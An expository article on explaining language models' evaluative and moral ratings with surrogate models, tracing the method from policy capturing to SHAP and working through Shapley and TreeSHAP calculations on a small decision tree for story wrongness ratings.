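# Explaining language model judgements with surrogate models and feature attribution

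## What a surrogate explanation of a language model's judgement is

A surrogate explanation uses a simpler model to describe how a complicated one behaves. A researcher trains the simpler model to imitate the complicated one, then examines the simpler model. Computer scientists have used this method on neural networks since the 1990s, and psychologists used a similar one on human judges decades earlier. More recently, researchers have applied it to the judgements of language models, the programs behind chatbots. A judgement here means a rating, grade or choice that a language model gives in response to an evaluative or moral prompt.

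Suppose a language model has rated the wrongness of 4,000 short stories from 0 to 10. In one story, a man sells a car he knows has bad brakes, two people are injured, and the seller later apologises. The model rates it 9. The rating alone doesn't show whether the deceit, the injuries or just the length of the story produced it. One could ask the model for its reasons, but the reply would be more generated text, which might not match what produced the 9. The surrogate method instead treats the 4,000 ratings as data and looks for properties of the stories that predict them.

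### The procedure

The method has seven steps: collect prompts, record the scores, code the features, train a surrogate, check its fidelity, compute attributions and interpret them. The target model is the language model under study.

The choice of prompts limits what later steps can show. If every story with a death in it is also long, no analysis can reliably separate the effect of the death from that of the length. Some researchers therefore construct their own prompts. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, asked two open models for the sum 3 + 2 after every possible combination of ten worked examples and a choice of instructions, 8,192 prompts in all. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, generated 20,000 imaginary patients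 at random, each with twenty risk factors for heart disease, and asked three older language models for every patient's ten-year risk. Other researchers use existing texts, such as student essays, and have to accept that some properties tend to occur together.

Recording the scores takes some care. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same story may get a 7 and then an 8; Han and colleagues collected ten answers per patient from each model. Some replies also contain no usable number. Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026), in *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, asked two models, in 12,000 conversations, to rate an act such as cheating or breaking the law from 0 to 100 and reply with the number only. They got 58 refusals and 44 hedged answers in prose. They recovered ratings by hand from 36 of the hedged answers, and these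 were lower than the plain numeric replies to the same questions, so discarding the hedged answers would have made the models look slightly more severe than they were.

A feature is a named, measurable property of a prompt. Each story becomes a row in a table, with columns for the number of people harmed, whether the harm was deliberate, whether anyone apologised, and how many words the story has. The surrogate's only information about a story is its row, so a missing column can hide a strong influence. Fourie and colleagues found that ratings varied with the user's profession, which a table describing only the acts would leave out. They revealed the profession early in each conversation, without any moral comment. For breaking the law, GPT-4.1 mini's average rating differed by 36 points between the most lenient and the harshest profession, and for deception, profession accounted for 73%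 of the variation in that model's ratings.

Next the researcher trains the surrogate to predict the target model's scores from the features. The training uses neither human raters' scores nor correct answers. The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* describes the same procedure for insurance pricing, with the opaque model's predictions as the training target. A second experiment by Han and colleagues illustrates why the choice of target matters. They asked the three language models to estimate kidney function from age, sex, race and a blood test, and fitted a regression to the answers. GPT-4's estimates were 15.3% higher for Black patients than for white patients with the same other values, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were 22.7% higher, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's were less than 1% higher. Kidney specialists once made such an adjustment for race but have since rejected it. A regression fitted to patients'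 measured kidney function would not have revealed how the language models used race.

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate reproduces the target model's scores on prompts the surrogate was not trained on. For ratings, researchers usually report it as R², the share of the variance in the scores that the surrogate reproduces. Fidelity is easy to confuse with accuracy. Han and colleagues ran their heart-disease surrogates on the records of 357,113 people in the UK Biobank, a large health database, and the surrogate of GPT-4 ranked people by risk slightly better than two standard clinical formulas did. This result is evidence of accuracy but doesn't establish fidelity, because a surrogate could predict heart disease well and still differ from GPT-4 in its answers.

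Attribution divides a prediction among the features, usually by Shapley value, which is a feature's average contribution over all possible orders of adding the features. Suppose the surrogate predicts 5.0 for the average story and 8.2 for the one about the car. Attribution might give 2.1 points to the deliberate deceit, 1.4 to the two injuries, 0.2 to the length and minus 0.5 to the apology. Added to the starting 5.0, these contributions make 8.2. The target model's score was 9, and the remaining 0.8 comes from whatever the surrogate failed to pick up, which no attribution of its prediction explains.

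Such a division of one prediction is a local explanation. A global explanation summarises the model's behaviour over many prompts, usually by averaging the absolute size of each feature's contributions. The two can differ and both be right. For example, an apology may have a small average contribution across 4,000 stories because few contain one, but still matter a good deal in the story being explained. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) makes the same point about explanations in general, that features which are important globally may be unimportant locally, and the reverse.

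Most of the risk lies in interpretation, the step that turns these numbers into a claim. A safe reading is that deliberate harm adds about two points to the surrogate's prediction for this story. The six earlier steps do not establish the much larger claim that the language model condemns deceit more than injury.

### Why trees

The surrogate can be any model simple enough to analyse. Much of the work on Shapley attributions uses decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests. The first test might be whether the harm was deliberate, and the next, for deliberate cases, whether it affected more than one person. Each path ends in the average score of the training stories that followed it. The training algorithm picks the tests that best separate high scores from low ones.

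A single tree is readable but crude, since it can predict only as many different values as it has end points. A tree ensemble combines the predictions of many trees. In a random forest, each tree is trained on a random sample of the stories, each test in a tree is selected from a random subset of the features, and the forest's prediction is the average over the trees. Gradient boosting adds small trees one at a time, training each to correct the errors left by the earlier ones, and sums their predictions.

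Trees can capture thresholds and interactions, which a plain linear regression cannot because it gives each feature one fixed weight. With a threshold, a second victim may raise the rating a great deal and a fifty-first not at all. With an interaction, the effect of one feature depends on another, as when an apology softens the rating of an accident but not of a fraud. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explainable AI for Trees* that a poor fit of this kind makes the explanation worse as well as the prediction. They simulated a medical outcome that depended only on age and body mass index, and gradually changed the effect of body mass index from a straight line to a curve. As the curve grew, the linear model placed more and more weight on features that had played no part in producing the outcome. However, the linear model predicted better than boosted trees as long as the relationship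 stayed nearly straight, and Han and colleagues preferred linear regressions because they are easy to read.

The other attraction of trees is that their Shapley values can be computed quickly. For an arbitrary model, the computation needed for exact Shapley values roughly doubles with each added feature. The TreeSHAP algorithm avoids this doubling for trees. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) used it in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* to explain a prediction from 1,000 trees over 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

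### When only the output is visible

The method requires only a score for each prompt from the target model, which suits commercial systems whose owners keep the internals private. Often even the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible next words are unavailable. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, an introduction to attribution methods, reports that GPT-5 and Claude do not supply them. Lauziere and colleagues could use the probability of the answer "5" as their score only because both of their models were open.

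One can also compute Shapley values directly on the language model, by deleting or replacing pieces of the prompt and querying the model again. The resulting attributions describe the language model itself rather than a surrogate, but they require many more calls. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* puts the number at a couple of hundred or more for each explanation, which would come to about 800,000 for the 4,000 stories. Training a surrogate would take 4,000 calls, or 40,000 with ten answers per story. Direct attribution also works on words and passages, whereas a property such as deliberateness may run through a whole story, so that deleting any one sentence would not remove it.

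### Where the method comes from

Psychologists faced the same problem with human experts, who gave ratings but could not always say how they had reached them. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, credit Hammond with the framework that led to much of the later work, a way of relating clinicians' judgements to the cues in front of them. The name "policy capturing" arose at Lackland Air Force Base in Texas in the early 1960s. In the Brunswik Society's *Comments on the distinction between "policy capturing" and "judgment analysis"* (2022), the statistician Joe Ward recalls that the Air Force wanted to assign people to the jobs where they would be most valuable, but nobody knew how valuable each person would be in each job. Career counsellors were already making the assignments, so Ward and two colleagues proposed fitting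 regressions to the counsellors' decisions and using the predictions as the missing values.

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, had already fitted such regressions and had warned against reading too much into them. Two of his judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information, and a weighted sum of the nine correlated 0.95 with one judge's ratings and 0.83 with the other's. Yet even if prediction were perfect, he wrote, "one cannot conclude that the mental process has been 'discovered'". His argument is a small piece of algebra. Take a judge whose ratings fit the formula

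$$J = \sqrt{X^2 + Y^2 + 2XY}$$

where X and Y are two test scores. For positive scores the formula $J = X + Y$ gives identical ratings, so the ratings cannot show which calculation the judge performed, if either. Hoffman took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula and different crystal structures, and a regression, in his view, gives something like the chemical formula of a judgement.

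The Air Force researchers were less cautious. Christal (1967), *Selecting a Harem—And Other Applications of the Policy-Capturing Model*, reports how a board of colonels rated the proper rank for 3,575 officer jobs. The researchers then tried nearly 200 candidate variables over eight months and arrived at nine that together correlated 0.92 with the board's ratings. A variable can improve the prediction without being something the judge considered, but in the paper's introductory fable, a king's statistician says that any characteristic which improves the prediction may be taken as one the king considered. Five of the nine variables were themselves ratings by other officers, of such things as how much planning a job required. The colonels may have responded to the same qualities in the job descriptions, or to others that correlate with them. In *Man vs Model of Man*, formulas fitted to clinicians'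 diagnoses were generally more valid than the clinicians' own diagnoses, so the formulas cannot have been copies of the clinicians.

In computer science, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* took up the idea in 1996. Their program, TREPAN, queried a trained neural network as a black box and grew a decision tree from its outputs. On a heart-disease data set, the tree agreed with the network on 94.1% of the test cases (its fidelity) and with the true diagnosis on 81.8% (its accuracy).

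TREPAN's tree was meant to approximate the whole network. LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues in 2016, instead explains one prediction at a time. It makes many altered copies of the input, records the black box's output for each, and fits a small linear model that gives the most weight to the copies closest to the original. In one demonstration, a classifier distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME traced a prediction to words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They showed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a sum of contributions from the features, and that only Shapley values divide the sum in a way that meets three conditions they thought desirable. TreeSHAP followed in 2018,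 and in 2019 Lundberg and colleagues built global explanations by combining many local ones.

### From the surrogate to the model, and from behaviour to reasons

A surrogate explanation of the story ratings has two gaps to cross before it says anything about why the car story got a 9.

The first gap is between the surrogate and the target model. TreeSHAP's attributions can be exact, but they describe only the surrogate's trees. High fidelity narrows the gap without closing it, because two surrogates can predict the target's judgements equally well and attribute them to features differently, especially when the features are correlated. Policy capturing encountered this problem long ago. According to *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing*, indices of a cue's importance often disagree when the cues are correlated. If longer stories also have more victims, a surrogate may attribute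 the victims' effect on the score to length.

The second lies between what the target model does and why it does it, and here Hoffman's warning applies to machines as much as to clinicians. *Represented but misread* (2026) fitted regressions from the policy-capturing tradition to language models' answers about the authorship of 300 short chat messages. Most of the models that had received further training after their initial training weighted the cues in the wrong direction. Yet simple classifiers trained on the same models' internal states showed that the cues were represented there. A surrogate fitted to the answers would have captured the backward weighting but would not have shown that the models represented the cues. In the case of the stories, one could lengthen the text while keeping the events the same to test whether length affects the target model's rating. This would not show what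 happens inside the model when it does.

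## How Shapley values are calculated from a tree ensemble

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published his formula in 1953 to solve a problem in game theory, which was how to divide a payoff that several players earn together so that each player's share reflects what that player contributed. In a surrogate explanation, the players are the features of a prompt and the payoff is the surrogate's prediction. A player's contribution can depend on who has already joined, so Shapley averaged it over every possible order of joining.

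### The formula and its properties

Let N be the set of features and M the number of features in it. For any subset S of the features, let v(S) be the surrogate's prediction when only the features in S take their values from the story. The Shapley value of feature i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The term in brackets is the change in the prediction when feature i is added to the features in S, and the sum covers every subset S that does not contain i. |S| is the number of features in S, and the exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. The fraction is the share of the M! possible feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, the fraction is 1/3 when S is empty or contains both of the other features, and 1/6 when S contains one of them.

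Laberge and Pequignot (2022), in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, set out the properties that single out this formula:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to v(N) − v(∅), the gap between the full prediction and the starting one.
- **Symmetry:** two features that make the same difference to every subset get the same value.
- **Null player:** a feature that never changes the prediction gets zero.
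- **Additivity:** if a prediction is the sum of two models' predictions, a feature's value is the sum of its values in the two models.

Shapley proved that no other rule has all four properties. For example, a rule that always added features in one fixed order would break symmetry, because the later of two equally necessary features would get all the credit for their joint effect. In a 2018 paper, Lundberg and colleagues tested whether people share the intuition behind symmetry. They showed 34 people a small tree in which fever and cough together raised the risk of a disease from an average of 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, which matches the Shapley values.

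The formula doesn't define v(S). A tree needs a value for every feature it tests, so leaving a feature out requires a rule for handling the missing value. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) lists three common rules. One replaces the missing feature with a fixed value. Another takes values for it from a background set of inputs and averages the resulting predictions. The third uses counts of training examples stored in the tree.

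### A worked example

Suppose the surrogate for the story ratings has only three features, each of them 0 or 1: serious harm (H), intent (I) and the victim's consent (C). It predicts wrongness as

$$g = 2 + 4H + I + 2HI - 3HC$$

A story with none of the three gets a 2. Harm adds 4 points and intent adds 1, with 2 more if the harm is intentional. Consent takes off 3 points, but only where there is harm. A tree with six end points, or leaves, makes the same predictions:

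```
Serious harm?
├─ no:  Intent?
│       ├─ no:  2
│       └─ yes: 3
└─ yes: Consent?
        ├─ no:  Intent?
        │       ├─ no:  6
        │       └─ yes: 9
        └─ yes: Intent?
                ├─ no:  3
                └─ yes: 6
```

In the story to be explained, a man breaks a friend's arm at the friend's own request. All three features are present and g = 6. The background is a single story with none of them, for which g = 2, so there are 4 points to divide among the features. Adding harm, then intent, then consent changes the prediction from 2 to 6, then to 9, then back to 6, so the contributions for this order are 4, 3 and −3. The contributions for the other five orders are calculated the same way.

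| Order | Harm | Intent | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, I, C | 4 | 3 | −3 |
| H, C, I | 4 | 3 | −3 |
| I, H, C | 6 | 1 | −3 |
| I, C, H | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| C, H, I | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| C, I, H | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **3.5** | **2** | **−1.5** |

The averages sum to 4, as the efficiency property requires. Consent contributes −3 in the three orders where harm comes before it and 0 in the other three, so its average is −1.5.

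Now let the background be all eight combinations of the features, equally weighted. Their average prediction is 4.25, which leaves only 1.75 points to divide. To find v(S), fix the features in S at 1, run the others through all their combinations and average the predictions:

| Features fixed at 1 | None | H | I | C | H, I | H, C | I, C | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v(S) | 4.25 | 6 | 5.25 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6 |

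Putting these numbers into the formula gives

$$\phi_H = \tfrac13(6-4.25) + \tfrac16(7.5-5.25) + \tfrac16(4.5-3.5) + \tfrac13(6-4.5) = 1.625$$

$$\phi_I = \tfrac13(5.25-4.25) + \tfrac16(7.5-6) + \tfrac16(4.5-3.5) + \tfrac13(6-4.5) = 1.25$$

$$\phi_C = \tfrac13(3.5-4.25) + \tfrac16(4.5-6) + \tfrac16(4.5-5.25) + \tfrac13(6-7.5) = -1.125$$

These sum to 1.75. The value of harm has dropped from 3.5 to 1.625, although the story and the surrogate are the same as before. The first set of values breaks down how much higher this story scores than one in which nobody is hurt, nothing is deliberate and nobody consents. The second set breaks down how much higher it scores than the average background story. Half of the background stories contain serious harm, so the harm in this story raises its score less relative to that average.

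Neither answer is more correct, and other backgrounds would give different answers. If the background is a story with the same intentional harm but no consent (g = 9), consent gets −3 and the other two features get zero, because only consent differs. A statement such as "harm contributed 3.5 points" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the background. Seldon's *TreeSHAP*, a software guide, recommends trying several backgrounds before relying on the explanations.

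### How TreeSHAP avoids listing the subsets

With thirty features, the formula requires predictions on more than a billion feature subsets. TreeSHAP avoids computing these predictions by working through the leaves of the trees.

The interventional variant compares the story with one background story at a time. Laberge and Pequignot published a full proof that it works, which the original paper had lacked. Shapley values are additive, so a feature's value in the ensemble is the sum of its values in the separate trees (or the average, for a random forest). Additivity also allows the calculation to be split by leaf, because a tree's prediction is a sum over its leaves. Each leaf contributes its own number if the input passes every test on the path to it, and zero otherwise.

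That leaves the contribution of a single leaf. At each test on the path to it, there are four possibilities:

1. Only the explained story passes. The leaf is then reachable only if the tested feature takes its value from the explained story.
2. Only the background story passes. The feature must then take its value from the background.
3. Both pass, so this test makes no difference.
4. Neither passes. No mixture of the two stories can reach the leaf, which contributes nothing.

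Suppose the path requires p features to come from the explained story and q from the background. Exactly one choice among these p + q features leads to the leaf, so almost every term in Shapley's sum is zero. For a leaf with the number w, each of the p features gets

$$+\,w\,\frac{(p-1)!\;q!}{(p+q)!}$$

and each of the q features gets

$$-\,w\,\frac{p!\;(q-1)!}{(p+q)!}$$

If the path requires the same feature to come from both stories, the leaf is unreachable and contributes nothing. In the example, with the featureless story as background, the six leaves give:

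| Leaf | From the explained story | From the background | Harm | Intent | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | H, I | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 (no harm) | I | H | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 6 (no consent) | H | I, C | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 9 | H, I | C | 1.5 | 1.5 | −3 |
| 3 (consent) | H, C | I | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 6 (consent) | H, I, C | none | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | | | **3.5** | **2** | **−1.5** |

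The totals match the averages over the six orders. The algorithm also skips unreachable leaves as it moves down the tree. If both stories take the same branch at a split, it follows only that branch. Otherwise, it follows both and records which story the feature must come from to reach each branch.

TreeSHAP repeats the calculation for each background story and averages the results. Lundberg and colleagues give the running time as proportional to T × R × L, where T is the number of trees, R the number of background stories and L the largest number of leaves in any tree. It doesn't depend on the number of features. For 1,000 trees with 64 leaves each and 200 background stories, each explanation takes about 13 million steps. The SHAP library's documentation suggests 100 to 1,000 background examples. A small sample adds noise, but newer algorithms can use far larger backgrounds. Nadel and Wettenstein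 explained 3 million predictions against 5 million background rows in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor.

### The tree-path-dependent variant

The tree-path-dependent variant uses counts recorded during training instead of a background sample. The counts show how many training examples reached each point in the tree. When a feature is missing, the algorithm follows both branches of any test on that feature and weights each branch by the share of training examples that took it. If 70% of the training stories at a test went left, the left branch gets a weight of 0.7 and the right branch 0.3.

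Doing this separately for every subset would again take exponential time, so the algorithm runs all the subsets down the tree together. Shapley's weights depend only on a subset's size, so at each point the algorithm stores only one running total per size. When it meets a test on a new feature, it multiplies the total for the subsets without that feature by the branch's share of the training examples. The subsets with the feature keep their full weight on the branch that the story takes and get zero weight on the other. At a leaf, the algorithm undoes each feature's update in turn to find how much difference that feature made. It also undoes a feature's earlier update when a path tests that feature again. Lundberg and colleagues put the number of steps at T × L × D², where D is the depth of the deepest tree. For 1,000 trees of depth six with 64 leaves each, this is about 2.3 million.

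Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, reach the same values by a different route. Instead of averaging over orders, they include each of the other features with probability p, find the average contribution of the feature of interest, and then average over all values of p from 0 to 1. In the example with the featureless background, harm adds 4 points, plus 2 if intent is present, minus 3 if consent is. Its average contribution is therefore 4 + 2p − 3p, and

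$$\phi_H = \int_0^1 (4 - p)\,dp = 3.5$$

For a real tree, the expression under the integral is a longer polynomial. Evaluating it at eight well-chosen values of p gives the exact integral for paths with up to 16 different features, and in their tests it was also accurate to machine precision on deeper trees. On twelve benchmarks, their program ran 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on ordinary processors, and it has replaced TreeSHAP in XGBoost, a widely used library for gradient boosting.

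Faster algorithms can be less accurate. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports timings on tree ensembles for classifying texts, some with trees 100 levels deep. TreeSHAP took between 27 and 1,707 milliseconds per text, and a faster variant, Linear TreeSHAP, took between 7 and 87. However, Li, Yu and Low (2026) found in *TreeGrad-Ranker* that rounding errors in Linear TreeSHAP could be up to 10¹⁵ times as large as those of their own algorithm. One simple check is whether the values and the starting prediction add up to the surrogate's output, as efficiency requires. The SHAP library runs this check by default.

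When the features are independent in the training data, the two variants of TreeSHAP give the same values. If the 4,000 training stories contained 500 of each combination, the path-dependent variant would also give 1.625, 1.25 and −1.125. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the variants give different values when features are correlated. The path-dependent values can then also vary with the layout of the tree.

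To see how, take only stories without consent, so that g = 2 + 4H + I + 2HI. Suppose half of them contain harm, half are intentional, and the two features agree in 80% of cases. One tree tests harm first and another tests intent first, but their predictions are identical. For a story with both features, g = 9 and the average is 5.3, so there are 3.7 points to divide:

| Method | Harm | Intent |
|---|---|---|
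| Path-dependent, tree tests harm first | 3.05 | 0.65 |
| Path-dependent, tree tests intent first | 1.70 | 2.00 |
| Interventional, either tree | 2.60 | 1.10 |

The difference arises when one feature is missing. Suppose the algorithm is given the value of intent but not of harm. The first tree tests for harm at the top, where the training stories divide evenly, so the algorithm computes 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 9 = 6. The second tree tests for harm within the branch for intentional stories, 80% of which contain harm, so the algorithm computes 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 9 = 7.8. As a result, the more important feature is harm in one tree and intent in the other, although the trees make the same predictions. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) proved in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* that such reversals can happen, and *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*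 (2024) gives a pair of equivalent trees whose values for one feature have opposite signs.

Even so, Wettenstein and colleagues describe the path-dependent variant as more widely used in practice because it is efficient. Li and colleagues prefer it because, they argue, the interventional variant relies on unrealistic inputs. Mixing two stories can produce a consenting victim in a story that has no victim. For a surrogate explanation, the interventional variant still seems the better default, since the aim is to describe the surrogate's predictions and the order of its tests is an accident of training. Researchers should report which variant they used. The SHAP library selects the interventional variant if the user supplies a background and the path-dependent one otherwise, so two people can get different values from the same surrogate without realizing that they used different variants.

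### Interaction values

A single number per feature mixes what the feature does alone with what it does in combination. In the example with the featureless background, harm's 3.5 includes half of the 2 points for intentional harm and half of the 3 points that consent takes off. SHAP interaction values separate these parts. For two features i and j, Lundberg and colleagues define

$$\Phi_{ij} = \frac12 \sum_{S} \frac{s!\,(M-2-s)!}{(M-1)!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\big]$$

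Here S runs over the subsets that contain neither i nor j, and s is the number of features in S. The bracket measures how much the effect of i changes when j is present. For harm and intent it is 9 − 6 − 3 + 2 = 2 without consent, and 6 − 3 − 3 + 2 = 2 with it. Counting the 1/2 in front of the sum, each case has a weight of 1/4, so the interaction value is 1. The same amount appears again with the two features in the other order, and together the two entries make up the 2 in the term 2HI. For harm and consent the bracket is −3 both times, which gives two entries of −1.5. Intent and consent don't interact. Subtracting a feature's interaction values from its Shapley value leaves its main effect, on the diagonal of the table:

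| | Harm | Intent | Consent | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 4 | 1 | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| Intent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Consent | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |

The values in the table match the formula for g. Consent has no main effect, and its whole value comes from its interaction with harm. This match depends on the background. Against the eight equally weighted combinations, consent has a main effect of −0.75 and an interaction value of −0.375 with harm. Half of the background stories contain harm, so consent lowers the prediction on average even before the method accounts for harm in this particular story. A main effect is thus an average over the background, and a non-zero one does not show that the feature acts alone.

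Software also differs in whether it halves the interaction value. For harm and intent, the SHAP library gives 1 in each of two cells, while Nadel and Wettenstein's definition, which doesn't divide by two, would give 2. Interaction values take longer to compute because the original algorithm repeats the TreeSHAP calculation for each feature. Some of the experiments with constructed dilemmas use interaction values.

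### From single stories to a ranking

A researcher usually wants to know which features matter across all 4,000 stories. The table below lists the local values for each of the eight combinations, calculated with all eight as the background.

| H | I | C | g | Harm | Intent | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1.875 | −0.75 | 0.375 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1.125 | −0.75 | −0.375 |
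| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −2.375 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1.625 | 0.75 | −0.375 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1.875 | −1.25 | 1.125 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1.125 | −1.25 | −1.125 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 2.375 | 1.25 | 1.125 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1.625 | 1.25 | −1.125 |

A feature gets a Shapley value even when it is absent from a story. A story without harm scores below average partly because nobody is hurt, so harm gets a negative value there. Consent gets a positive value in stories that lack it, because its absence raises the score.

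Each of the last three columns averages to exactly zero, as interventional values always do when the stories being explained also serve as the background. If harm adds 3.5 points going from story A to story B, it subtracts 3.5 going from B to A, and the comparisons include both directions. The signed average would therefore rank harm no higher than a feature that the surrogate ignores.

This is why global explanations average absolute values. The mean absolute values are 1.75 for harm, 1.00 for intent and 0.75 for consent. A "feature importance" bar chart plots these means, which measure how far each feature typically moves a prediction from the background average.

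The 0.75 for consent doesn't show the direction of the effect, since it would be the same for a surrogate in which consent made harm worse by 3 points. It also averages over two very different groups of stories. Consent's value has a size of 1.125 in stories with harm and 0.375 in stories without. In a harmless story, g doesn't depend on consent at all, and the 0.375 comes from comparisons with background stories that do contain harm. Someone who wants to know whether consent matters in harmless stories should use only harmless stories as the background, and consent's value would then be zero.

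Averaging also hides rare but strong effects. Lundberg and colleagues trained boosted trees to predict deaths among 14,407 Americans from health measurements taken in the early 1970s. Blood protein had a small mean absolute Shapley value, but for a few people a high level was among the largest contributions to their predicted risk.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance is an older way of ranking features. The researcher shuffles one column of the table, so that each story gets its value for that feature from a randomly chosen story, and measures how much the model's error rises. Suppose g reproduces the language model's scores perfectly and the eight combinations are equally common. Shuffling consent changes its value in half of the stories. Half of those contain harm, and their predictions move by 3 points, which gives a squared error of 9. The mean squared error rises from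 zero to 9 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 2.25. The same calculation gives 2.5 for intent and 7.75 for harm.

The order is the same as before, but the gaps are different. Consent is now close to intent because squaring gives extra weight to large changes, and consent has a large effect in a few stories, while intent often has a small one. With other numbers, the order could change too.

Permutation importance requires the language model's actual scores, since it measures error against them, while SHAP values require only the surrogate's predictions. Suppose the surrogate has learned a chance pattern in the number of commas. Its predictions vary with that number, so the feature gets a positive mean absolute SHAP value. On new stories, however, shuffling the comma counts would not make the predictions worse and might improve them. A feature with a high SHAP ranking but near-zero permutation importance on new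 stories is therefore a sign of overfitting. Permutation importance does not give values for individual stories or show whether a feature raises or lowers the score. Like the interventional variant of SHAP, it also creates unrealistic combinations of feature values when features are correlated.

Tree software often reports two other measures, "gain" (the total reduction in training error from splits on a feature) and the number of splits on the feature. Lundberg and colleagues showed in 2018 that both can mislead. They changed their fever-and-cough tree so that cough had an additional effect of its own. Permutation importance and mean absolute SHAP values correctly ranked cough above fever, but gain and split counts did not.

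### Reading a beeswarm plot

A beeswarm plot shows the individual SHAP values that a bar chart averages. Each feature has a row, and the rows are usually sorted by mean absolute SHAP value, with the largest at the top. Each row has one dot per story. The dot's horizontal position is the feature's SHAP value for that story, and its colour shows the feature's own value, typically red for high and blue for low. Dots that would overlap are stacked vertically, so a row is thicker where many stories have similar SHAP values.

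With 500 stories of each combination, the consent row would have four piles of 1,000 dots. The two red piles, for stories with consent, would be at −1.125 and −0.375, and the two blue piles, for stories without it, would be at 0.375 and 1.125. Red on the left means consent lowers the predicted wrongness. In the harm and intent rows, red would be on the right.

Two dots of the same colour at different positions reveal an interaction, because the same feature value contributed different amounts in different stories. The plot doesn't show which other feature is responsible, but one can find out by plotting the SHAP value of consent against the value of consent and colouring the dots by harm, or by computing the interaction values. In the mortality data of Lundberg and colleagues, a blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted log-hazard (the logarithm of the death rate) by 0.2 to 0.6. Colouring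 the dots by age showed that age accounted for most of this spread, because high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more in younger people.

The horizontal axis has the same units as the surrogate's output. For ratings from 0 to 10, these are points on that scale. If the language model makes a yes-or-no choice and the surrogate is an XGBoost classifier, the SHAP library by default explains the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". The change in probability from a SHAP value of 1 then depends on the starting probability. It raises a prediction of 50% to 73%, but a prediction of 98% only to just over 99%.

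## Choosing features and measuring fidelity

The worked example started from a finished surrogate with three features. A researcher with 4,000 real ratings first has to choose the features, then measure how much of the ratings they account for. If the features leave out an influence on the ratings, such as a story's tone, the surrogate either attributes its effect to features that correlate with it or fails to reproduce it.

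### Features from the experimenter or from the text

The easiest features to interpret are those an experimenter builds into the prompts. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, had language models write 200 cover letters for a software security job. The letters varied in 18 properties, such as years of experience, education and the prestige of the last employer. The researchers kept these properties nearly uncorrelated and limited their correlation with the letter's length, so that each one's effect could be measured separately. However, this method can't measure the effect of a property nobody varied. If no letter mentions a career break, the scores can't show whether a judge penalises one. Letters can also differ in ways nobody planned, for instance if applicants from prestigious employers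 come across as more confident.

A program can compute features of existing texts, such as word count, number of spelling errors and average sentence length. Anyone who runs the same program gets the same numbers, and each number is easy to understand. But such features capture meaning poorly. A count of the word "sorry", for example, includes its use in apologies, in refusals to apologise and in "a sorry state". Large sets of features are also hard to take in. One study of essay scores uses 61, and an older set for predicting persuasion has 3,205.

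### Features rated by a language model

A language model can answer questions that can't be settled by counting words, such as whether the seller knew about the brakes. *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment* (Kwon, Levine and Tenenbaum, 2023) used language models this way to predict people's moral judgements. In a fuller version of the work, Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2024) had GPT-4 answer questions about 148 scenarios in which someone breaks a rule, for example by cutting in line. The questions included how much worse off the person would otherwise be, and a simple formula turned the answers into a predicted judgement. The predictions were 84.1% accurate, compared with 88.1% when people answered the questions.

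Part of the difference may arise because GPT-4 estimated the cost of repairing damaged property more accurately than people did. People's judgements presumably depend on their own estimates, which were often too high. The same problem could occur when the target is a language model. If the model misreads a story, a column with the correct facts will predict its rating less well than a column with the misreading.

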